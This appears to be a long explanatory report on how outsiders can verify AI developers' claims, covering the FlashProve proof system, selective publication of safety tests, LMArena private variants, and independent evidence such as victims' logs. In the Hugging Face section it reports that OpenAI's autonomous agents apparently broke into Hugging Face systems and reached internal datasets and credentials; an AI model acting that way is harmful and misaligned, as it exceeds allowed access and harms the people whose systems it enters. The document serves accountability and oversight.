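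A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. FlashProve therefore replaces the model's more complicated functions with tables of whole numbers. It also doesn't verify random choices, so its strict test checks whether a token was the model's highest-scoring one.

The developer makes the proof by running the integer version on the prompt and recording the intermediate numbers. These numbers must satisfy a long list of equations, and a false record breaks at least one. Checking every equation directly would take about as much work as running the model, so FlashProve encodes the record with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the numbers as points on a curve and calculates many more points on the same curve.

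Two different curves of this kind can cross only a limited number of times. If the encoded record is twice as long as the original, the encoded versions of two records that differ in a single number will disagree at more than half of their points. The chance that thirty random spot checks all miss the difference is less than one in a billion. The developer can't prepare for the checks, because it has to commit to the encoded record first, and a hash of that commitment determines which points to check. The full protocol is much more complicated, but it depends on this effect.

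Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can then run a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects the proof without needing the weights or a GPU.

### Proving a 1,000-prompt evaluation

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick. The model has about 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The system proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

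An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, at its average speed, takes about nine seconds. The FlashProve figures are also Anthropic's own, but the code and Maverick's weights are public, so others can repeat those measurements with one large GPU and about 290 GB of memory.

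For an evaluation with 1,000 prompts, each using the full 1,024 tokens, the burden would be:

| | One request | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | About 19 GB |
| Checking, one proof at a time | 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| Proving on one H100 | 9.3 seconds | 2.6 hours |

The checking could probably go much faster. A single thread can check a proof in only 21 seconds, so the other 23 threads add little speed. If the computer had enough memory to check 24 proofs at once, one on each thread, it would finish all 1,000 in about 15 minutes.

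Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for running models, took on the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. That much extra computation is modest for an evaluation but huge for a service with millions of customers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes longer per token, so the multiple for writing would be lower.

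A service could do less computation by proving only a sample of its replies. If it had used a different model for 1 per cent of them, an auditor who picked 300 replies at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that the service could not validly prove. The auditor would have to pick the sample after the service had sent the replies. Otherwise the service could use the right model for the sample and a cheaper one for everything else.

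### Why an honest provider could fail

For now, failing such an audit is very weak evidence of cheating, because an honest service would nearly always fail too unless it ran the integer version for its customers. Ticong found in FlashProve's documentation that none of 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model matched the integer version's first choice at every position. Solberg reports that FlashProve's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the differences were independent.

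FlashProve can also apply a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the model's first choice, within set limits. More of the honest replies would pass, but Ticong points out that passing under this rule doesn't establish how the text was generated.

Someone relying on a proof also has to know which tokens it covers. In Anthropic's main benchmark, each proof covered one token out of a window of 1,024. Anthropic also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, so there is little reason to accept a proof that covers less. Even when every token is checked, according to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. A test for dangerous advice could therefore miss advice that was in the removed part.

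The integer version is another variant of the model, so a developer could prove that it produced every answer in a safety evaluation while selling the floating-point version. These two versions would be much more alike than Meta's two versions of Maverick, but outsiders would still need evidence that the evaluation's results applied to the product.

The commitment raises a similar problem, because a proof links an answer to a commitment, not to a product name. Meta could have committed to its experimental Maverick and truthfully proved that this model wrote every answer on LMArena. To detect that the downloadable version was different, LMArena would have had to require proofs from that version against the same commitment. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell which weights a commitment refers to, but they can check that evaluators and customers receive proofs against the same commitment.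 To do this, they need to get the commitment's identifier from someone other than the service they are checking.

### What FlashProve can't yet handle

The limit of 1,024 tokens leaves out many of the most important safety tests. It is enough for a multiple-choice question about biology, but a model that spends an hour trying to break into a network produces a far longer log. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which some developers would refuse to disclose. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could also leak information about the weights.

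Anthropic proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The guarantee extends to a slow verifier written in Lean. A faster C++ verifier, intended for everyday use, has given the same results on every test proof, but neither it nor the prover, the program that creates the proofs, has a formal guarantee. A bug in the verifier might let it accept a false proof, and a bug in the prover might expose the weights. Anthropic also says the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

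Nobody can use FlashProve to check a reply from Claude today. Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its own products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*.

### Rival proof systems

Proofs from Solberg's system, Sable, cover a whole reply, including its random choices and the point at which it ends. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, and took 398 seconds to prove that many with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. But its proofs range from 106 to 477 MiB, and each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models. An auditor could run such a model directly, but would then have to pay for a large GPU.

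Sable also requires an integer version of the model. Solberg found that converting Qwen2.5-32B to integers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8.3 per cent. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A provider might accept this loss of performance, but it would have to repeat its safety tests on the integer version.

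Song, an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, wants to avoid the integer version. In FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its model normally and later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within rounding error. At the default settings, however, a provider could get away with skipping just under half of the computation, or replacing just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering this limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has demonstrated the system mostly on small models and has not finished the mathematical argument that its newest version keeps the weights secret.

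Infobae also mentions Attestable, a company that reports proving between 53 and 77 tokens per second with a different model. It has not published its code, so outsiders have to take its word for these speeds.

### Valid proofs of unhelpful results

Developers could eventually use such systems to back up the scores they publish. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes how to package proofs of many answers into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public questions. If developers published an attestation with each benchmark score, readers would no longer have to trust them about which weights produced it.

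The attestation would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on the answers, or if the questions had little to do with the danger in dispute. It also would not show whether the developer had withheld other results.

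## Allowing for results that were not released

A cryptographic proof can tie a published score to a model, but the developer may have run other tests and kept quiet about them. Suppose it publishes three safety tests, and its model passed all three. Suppose too that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. If the developer ran only those three, the likelihood ratio is

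**(0.9 ÷ 0.5)³ = 1.8³ ≈ 5.8**

and a reader who started at even odds should now be 85 per cent confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and released only three that the model had passed. It could do this whenever the model passed at least three, which a safe model would almost always do. A dangerous model is as likely to pass each test as to fail it, so all 1,024 possible sequences of passes and failures are equally likely. Only 56 of them contain fewer than three passes, so a dangerous model would also pass at least three tests about 94.5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and the reader should be 51 per cent confident that the model is safe.

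| Tests the developer ran | Likelihood ratio of three published passes | Confidence that the model is safe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 85% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 51% |

A single unpublished test roughly halves the ratio. Readers usually don't know how many tests the developer ran, and that uncertainty alone should make them much less confident. A reader who thinks three tests and ten tests are equally likely should end up about 62 per cent confident.

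A developer with a safe model would do much better to publish every result, including failures. Nine passes and one failure give a likelihood ratio of about 40, so the reader should be almost 98 per cent confident that the model is safe. Yet three passes and no failures probably look better to most people than a report that includes a failure.

Real tests are rarely independent. If all ten contain similar questions, a dangerous model that passes one will tend to pass the others, so both the 5.8 and the 40 overstate the evidence that the model is safe.

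### Why silence could mean the worst

Economists have an argument that selective release should not work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a man selling a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he states the exact number.

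The same reasoning works with test scores from 0 to 100. If readers assume that silent developers have an average score of 50, every developer with a higher score will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling, and it continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds several facts about his product. If the buyer in his model can take in only some of them, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A system card with room for only ten of forty results could work the same way if readers knew there were forty.

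The argument depends on three conditions:

1. Readers know that the evidence exists.
2. The developer can release it at no cost.
3. The developer can't fake it.

If all the conditions held, a law against lying would be enough, and nobody would need to order developers to publish. The authentication methods in earlier sections help with the third condition. The second fails when publication would help attackers, as discussed at the end of this section. But the first is the condition outsiders most often can't rely on. Milgrom was open about how much he had assumed here. The buyer in his model can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do. He suggested studying the case where nobody else can verify how many facts the salesman has, but left that problem to others.

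### When the developer may have nothing to release

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their company's earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed one answer, that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain why this stops the unraveling. Managers with no news are average as a group, so those with bad news can stay silent too and get a better price than they deserve.

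The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let a model's quality be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the probability that the developer has evidence of it. A developer with evidence compares its quality with what readers would infer from silence, and publishes only if its quality is higher. Call the cut-off *x*. Silent developers are then of two kinds:

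- Some have no evidence. This happens with probability 1 − *p*, and their average quality is ½.
- Some have evidence of a quality below *x* and hide it. This happens with probability *px*, and their average quality is *x*/2.

The average quality of all silent developers is therefore

**[(1 − p) × ½ + px × x/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + px]**

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *x*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

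**px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0**

and the positive solution is

**x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p**

If *p* is 0.75, then *x* = (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 1/3, so developers hide every result below one-third. Half of all developers release nothing, and of those, half have no result and half are hiding one.

| Probability that the developer has evidence | It hides results below | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
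|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As *p* approaches 1, the cut-off falls to zero and the model gives Grossman's result, but the cut-off falls slowly. Even when developers have evidence 99 times out of 100, those with the worst 9 per cent of results stay quiet, and these results matter most for safety. Readers treat an AI model that scored 0.02 the same as one that scored 0.09.

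Readers should interpret silence according to how likely it is that the developer ran the test. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that, for a single sender and a fixed cut-off, silence is more likely to be concealment when the sender is more likely to have evidence. Learning that a developer ran a test is therefore useful even without learning the result.

Jung and Kwon also described one way companies reveal that they withheld information. Suppose an outside laboratory reports that a model helped with 60 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. The developer replies the next morning that its own figure, from a test two months earlier, was only 35 per cent. The reply may be true, but it also shows that the developer already had that figure when it published a system card without it.

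The models assume that a company cares only about the impression it makes today, which is too cynical. Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than such models can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its monitoring of contractors is also hard to explain with these models. The percentages in the table are best read as describing a developer that hides whatever it benefits from hiding.

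### Do readers distrust silence enough?

The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory with 324 people. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a close guess, and senders earned more for a high one. Everyone knew that the sender had seen the number, so receivers should have taken silence to mean a 1.

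About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Hiding a 2 earned more on average than revealing it, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. When asked what they believed, receivers knew that almost nobody revealed a 1, but they underestimated how many senders revealed a 2 or a 3. They therefore thought a hidden number was more likely to be a 2 or 3 than it was.

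Playing both roles didn't correct this. Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. Telling players late in the session how often senders overall had revealed each number wasn't enough either. Players came to behave as the theory predicts only in a version in which they learned the true number after each of 45 rounds.

Readers of system cards almost never get feedback like that, because nobody tells them afterwards what the missing results were. Their first reaction to a missing result is therefore likely to be too generous. The experiment can't show by how much, since a professional regulator may be harder to fool than a laboratory volunteer. Jin and colleagues warn against assuming the effect is the same size in real markets. They cite an earlier auction experiment in which buyers bid against each other and prices unravelled much as the theory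 predicts. But they also cite evidence that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release and that audiences don't fully allow for it.

Readers' skepticism may also affect how much companies publish. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes a market that can settle into either of two states with the same costs. Companies disclose often in the state where investors are suspicious of silence, but disclose less and come out better off where investors are more relaxed. The analogy with AI is loose, but it gives readers a reason to ask about missing results even when they expect no answer.

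### Meta's 27 private variants

The previous section described how Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena and released another. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated how many versions companies had tried on the site before choosing one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on LMArena, as they acknowledged in the paper.

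Companies test unreleased models under false names on LMArena, a site where visitors compare models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, along with models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, and none from academic laboratories. Models' answers about who made them are imperfect evidence, though Cai and colleagues found that they usually name the right developer. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. The paper's abstract for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attributes the variants only to "one provider".

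Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck in which visitors voted and which opponents the model faced. The highest score usually belongs to a lucky variant, so on average it overstates that variant's quality. If the scores of equally good variants follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2.

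The dispute is mainly about how many points that adds. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200. They report in the body of their paper that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. The two figures can't both be right for one simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the fair criticism that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the gain followed from this choice. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

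LMArena's figure is plausible if it refers to luck alone. With 3,000 votes for each variant, chance would typically move a score by about six points, and the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be roughly 14 points too high. But companies' variants differ in quality, so picking the best of them brings a larger gain.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is right, but a company that is allowed to keep the better of two scores benefits from such noise. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the variants.

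LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the company then releases the variant that scored highest, because customers get the better model and fresh votes gradually correct for luck in the first score. Meta didn't release its highest-scoring variant of Llama 4. Fresh votes also arrive after the launch, when the press may already have reported the first score.

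The two sides disagree about whether LMArena favored large companies. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that benefited a few of them. LMArena said it had published the policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. But LMArena confirmed it publishes results only for publicly available models. So neither side disputes the most important fact here, that a company could test many variants and the public would see scores only for those it released.

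Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena planned a smaller change. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A company that tested exactly ten would not get the label, and readers still wouldn't see the scores of the variants it had dropped.

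### Finding out which tests are missing

An outsider can start by asking the developer how often it ran this particular test, on which checkpoints and in which set-ups, and how it decided which runs to report. Asking only how many tests it ran is too vague, because a company may run the same automatic test on hundreds of checkpoints during training and could truthfully give almost any number. "We report every run on the final checkpoint" is a useful answer because readers then know what the published score represents, and a former employee or an external assessor could later show that the answer was false. A refusal to answer is weak evidence on its own, but the reader should then use one of the lower rows of the first table.

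An outsider can find some missing tests without the developer's help by comparing its previous system card with the new one. The developer may have had good reasons for dropping a test. Models may have come to pass it so easily that another pass would show very little, as had happened by February 2026 with most of Anthropic's automatic tests of AI research ability. Staff may also have found a mistake in the marking or replaced the test with a harder one. Any of these reasons can be given in one sentence, so it is worth asking for an explanation if the new card doesn't include one.

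A company can also change what a test measures while keeping its name. In the new card, it may allow fewer attempts, use a different pass mark, or merge five scores into one average that hides the worst of them. The outsider should therefore compare the test conditions as well as the names, using the six parts of a claim from an earlier section.

An outsider can also check the system card against the developer's safety policy. If the developer promised in the policy to run a particular test before every launch and the system card doesn't mention it, either the developer broke its promise or it has a result it hasn't published. The relevant version of the policy is the one in force at launch, which may exist only in a web archive.

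Dye's model helps outsiders decide how suspicious to be of each missing result. A company that ran a test last year still has the questions and the software, and can usually repeat it with little extra work, so the probability that it has a new result might be 0.9. In the model, silence would then mean concealment 68 per cent of the time. If the company's policy requires the test, the probability might be 0.99, and silence would mean concealment 90 per cent of the time. For a test that only an outside critic has proposed, the figures might be 0.5 and 29 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, and real developers are not always as calculating as those in the model, but the order of the three cases is probably right.

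This check can discourage developers from publishing results. Jin and colleagues cite work by Grubb showing that a company may withhold even good news, because publishing it now would make later silence harder to explain. If outsiders criticize only dropped tests, a developer that has always published very little will face little criticism. It therefore helps to compare the list with competitors' system cards as well. If four companies report a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, the fifth should explain why, even if it has never reported one.

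The developer may also have chosen not to run a test. Jin and colleagues mention an older theoretical result, by Matthews and Postlewaite, that sellers may choose not to test their product so that nobody can demand the results. Such a developer has no result to hide in Dye's sense, so publishing every result it holds would not help. But if the test is cheap and the danger is serious, readers should take the developer's choice not to run it into account.

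### Registering tests in advance

A developer could remove much of this guesswork by announcing its tests before running them, as drug companies do with many clinical trials. Each public entry would identify the checkpoint, tasks, set-up, number of attempts, pass mark and date for publishing the result. The developer could put details that would help someone cheat or cause harm into a hash commitment instead. Readers would then know that the evidence existed or soon would. If the date passed without a result, they could assume the worst about it, as Grossman's buyers do about the apples.

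Registration also protects against changes to the outcome measure, like those in the misleading antidepressant articles. A developer that registers "success within ten attempts" can't easily switch to "success on the first attempt" after seeing the scores.

But an AI test is much easier to rehearse than a drug trial. Nobody can quietly run a trial on 2,000 heart patients before registering it, but a developer can run ten safety tests overnight, register the three that its model passed, and run those three again in public. If the model performs the same way both times, the registered passes have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, the same as without registration.

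It is safer for the developer to register its list of tests before it finishes training the model, because it can't yet know which ones the model will pass, though results from earlier checkpoints may give it a fair idea. It is safer still if an outside body writes the questions, keeps them secret until the official run and publishes every score. An outsider who finds a registered result should therefore compare the date of the entry with the date of the tested checkpoint and ask who had the questions in between.

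Registration should not discourage unplanned testing. Staff who spend an afternoon trying to provoke bad behavior may find a problem that no one had planned to test for, and that finding counts even if no one registered the test. Unplanned testing is much less convincing when it finds nothing, because readers don't know how many other sessions the company left out of its report.

### Withholding for security

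Developers object that they have good reasons to withhold some results, such as a model's answers about nerve agents. They argue that assuming the worst about unreleased results penalizes companies for being careful.

The objection is right if the decision to withhold didn't depend on the result. Suppose a developer decides, before running ten tests, not to publish results from the seven that involve weapons. The model passes the other three. The developer didn't choose these three because the model passed them, so their likelihood ratio is still 5.8, and the reader should be 85 per cent confident rather than 51.

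But the withheld tests also can't count in the developer's favor. Ten published passes would have given a ratio of about 357 and made the reader more than 99 per cent confident. The three published tests had nothing to do with weapons, so they are poor support for any claim that the model won't help people make weapons. A developer that withholds its evidence for a claim can't expect readers to believe the claim, even if withholding the evidence was entirely justified.

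Security decisions about what to publish often depend on the result, even when everyone involved is honest. If a model refuses every request about nerve agents, the company can safely publish the transcripts, but if it gives useful answers, the company has to keep them secret. Suppose that a careful company withholds its transcripts after 80 per cent of failed tests and 20 per cent of passed ones. A reader who initially thought a pass and a failure equally likely should, on learning that the transcripts were withheld, think it 80 per cent likely that the model failed.

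Smith also presents a model by Robert Verrecchia in which releasing evidence has a fixed cost, *c*. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a developer publishes only if its quality is at least 2*c*, so silent developers have an average quality of *c*. If the cost is zero, silence implies the lowest quality, as Grossman argued. At a cost of 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent, and their average quality is 0.2, which is low but not the lowest possible. At 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, so silence reveals nothing.

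*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which lets the cost of disclosure vary, gives another reason not to assume the worst about unreleased results. Every company may disclose if readers treat silence as worthless. But whenever an outcome with some silence is also possible, full disclosure fails a standard test of whether an outcome would last, because silent companies could offer an explanation that readers ought to believe.

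How far security excuses a gap therefore depends on what the developer withheld. A transcript with instructions for making a nerve agent is very dangerous to release, but the number of tests isn't, and the number the model failed usually isn't either. A developer that cites security for withholding the transcripts but also omits the number of tests hasn't explained the second omission. It could publish that number and a hash of the transcripts, and show the transcripts to an assessor with the right clearance.

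Readers can also check whether the company applies its rule consistently. If it published detailed results from its weapons tests last year, when the model passed, and discovers a security problem with the same tests this year, the result has probably influenced the decision. If it has withheld such details for every model, and wrote the rule down before testing this one, the security explanation is much more credible. (A later section considers Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's assessment.)

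## Finding evidence the developer does not control

When a developer won't release its results, outsiders can sometimes answer the same questions with evidence from other sources. Customers can run the released model themselves, companies harmed by a model keep their own logs, and specialists know what their field had already discovered. The value of such evidence depends largely on how independent its source is of the developer.

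### When two sources count as two

Two sources are independent if someone who knew whether the claim was true could not use one source to predict the other. A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent sources, so two sources with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which takes the reader from even odds to 90 per cent. If a company post has a ratio of 3, ten news reports that rewrite it still have a combined ratio of only 3, because reporters would have rewritten the post whether or not it was true. A reader who treated the reports as independent would multiply ten threes, get 59,049, and feel almost certain.

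A quick way to check whether a source is independent is to ask whether it would also be wrong if the developer were wrong. A reporter who rewrote the company's post would repeat its errors, but a customer who ran the evaluation herself probably wouldn't, unless she used the same faulty questions.

It often takes some tracing to see how few sources a set of news articles relies on. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had already found it. Four articles about the claimed discovery together gave readers only one witness on who was first. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) all drew on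 what Mestre told CNN. The fourth, the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), is a reprinted *New York Times* article.

News outlets can also repeat praise without saying that the developer supplied it. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's own news release quoted Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, calling the work "genuinely intriguing". Recul printed the same words without mentioning the release. Although Zhang may well have meant them, Anthropic chose whom to quote.

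An assessor who sees only the material a company selected is only partly independent. Suppose half of all false safety claims rest on marking errors in the transcripts the company hands over, and the other half rest on problems in transcripts it leaves out. The assessor notices 90 per cent of the problems in whatever she reads and never rejects a true claim. If she reads only the company's selection, she endorses 55 per cent of false claims, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If she reads everything, she endorses only 10 per cent of them, and the ratio is 10.

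METR labels its risk assessments to show whether the developer was involved. Of the 22 on its list, 19 are labeled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. In the title of its August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents, METR calls the investigation "independent", while its list labels it a partnership. Both descriptions can be right, since METR could draw its own conclusions while depending on OpenAI for access.

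### Repeating the test on the public model

Claims about a publicly available model are the easiest to corroborate, because outsiders can rerun the tests. METR does this for leading public models, and published a capability update on 20 November 2026. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so a skeptic can redo the calculation.

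METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it altogether, because its capacity is limited. Old models also disappear. When it revised its method in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, some needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too weak to affect the trend. An outsider who wants to check a claim should therefore run the test, or at least save the model's answers, while the model is still on sale. (The company may also be serving a different version from the one it tested, as an earlier section explained.)

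Outsiders can also use published scores to study the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability, then compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

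But a public model shows only the minimum its developer can do. The company may have a stronger unreleased model, and the public version may refuse requests that an internal version would carry out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that analysts who look only at public models could argue that ability jumped with Claude Mythos but the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once they include internal models, which raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Nobody could have worked out the higher figure from public models, because it depends on results from models that only the developer could run.

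Outsiders who rerun a benchmark also reproduce its faults. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks like METR's favor clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task its models could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

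Naam's evidence against METR's outside measurements comes from developers, who chose what to release. He makes little use of data from Anthropic because it has not published the same detail. The comparison is still valuable because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. METR's tasks may be too tidy, and a company's usage figures may reflect which jobs its staff gave the model. If the two had agreed, neither weakness could easily have explained the agreement.

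### Records kept by those affected

On 16 July 2026 the sharing site Hugging Face announced an intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause.

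The public knew about the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI had no chance to decide whether people should hear about it. OpenAI did have some control over whether they learned who was responsible, because Hugging Face's logs recorded what had happened on Hugging Face's systems, and the link to OpenAI was in OpenAI's records.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts are much stronger evidence together than either is alone, because each company kept its own logs for its own purposes and OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by accepting the blame. Press coverage adds little. For example, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, relayed Hugging Face's account, so it is not independent evidence of the break-in.

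Victims also have interests that can affect what they report. Hugging Face reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, which was reassuring for its users. The company was in a good position to know, but it was still investigating when it wrote this. An outsider could give more weight to its admission that the attacker had reached internal datasets and credentials, because admitting this was bad for its reputation.

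This kind of evidence exists only when a model affects somebody who notices and keeps records. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to ask for records.

### Asking specialists who know the field

Developers often claim that a model has discovered something new, and outside specialists may know that it isn't new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The post soon disappeared. Bloom could settle the question quickly because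 the solutions were already published and he had written the list.

The enzyme dispute is harder because the earlier work was unpublished. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One copy found a repeating pattern beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a microbial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

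Mestre had used Claude extensively for his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. He and his colleagues were customers of Anthropic, not collaborators. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that Claude had much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

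The dispute involves several claims, and different people hold the evidence for each:

| Claim | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeating pattern exists | The DNA sequences | Any biologist with access to the database |
| Nobody had noticed it before | Mestre's dated drafts | Mestre, and Anthropic as the host of his account |
| Claude found it with little human direction | The prompts and transcripts | Anthropic |
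| Claude learned nothing about it from Mestre's work | Training and access records | Anthropic |

Mestre could make progress on the second claim by showing his drafts to a biologist both sides trust. Copies in a supervisor's email or a university backup would be better evidence than copies on his own computer, because he could not have altered them afterwards. But even proof that he was first would not show that Claude had used his work. Two groups that search the same family of enzymes can easily find the same pattern, and many biologists use Claude.

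NDTV reported that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' conversations. The company would probably say this whether or not it was true, and outsiders can't check. It did acknowledge that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene next to them.

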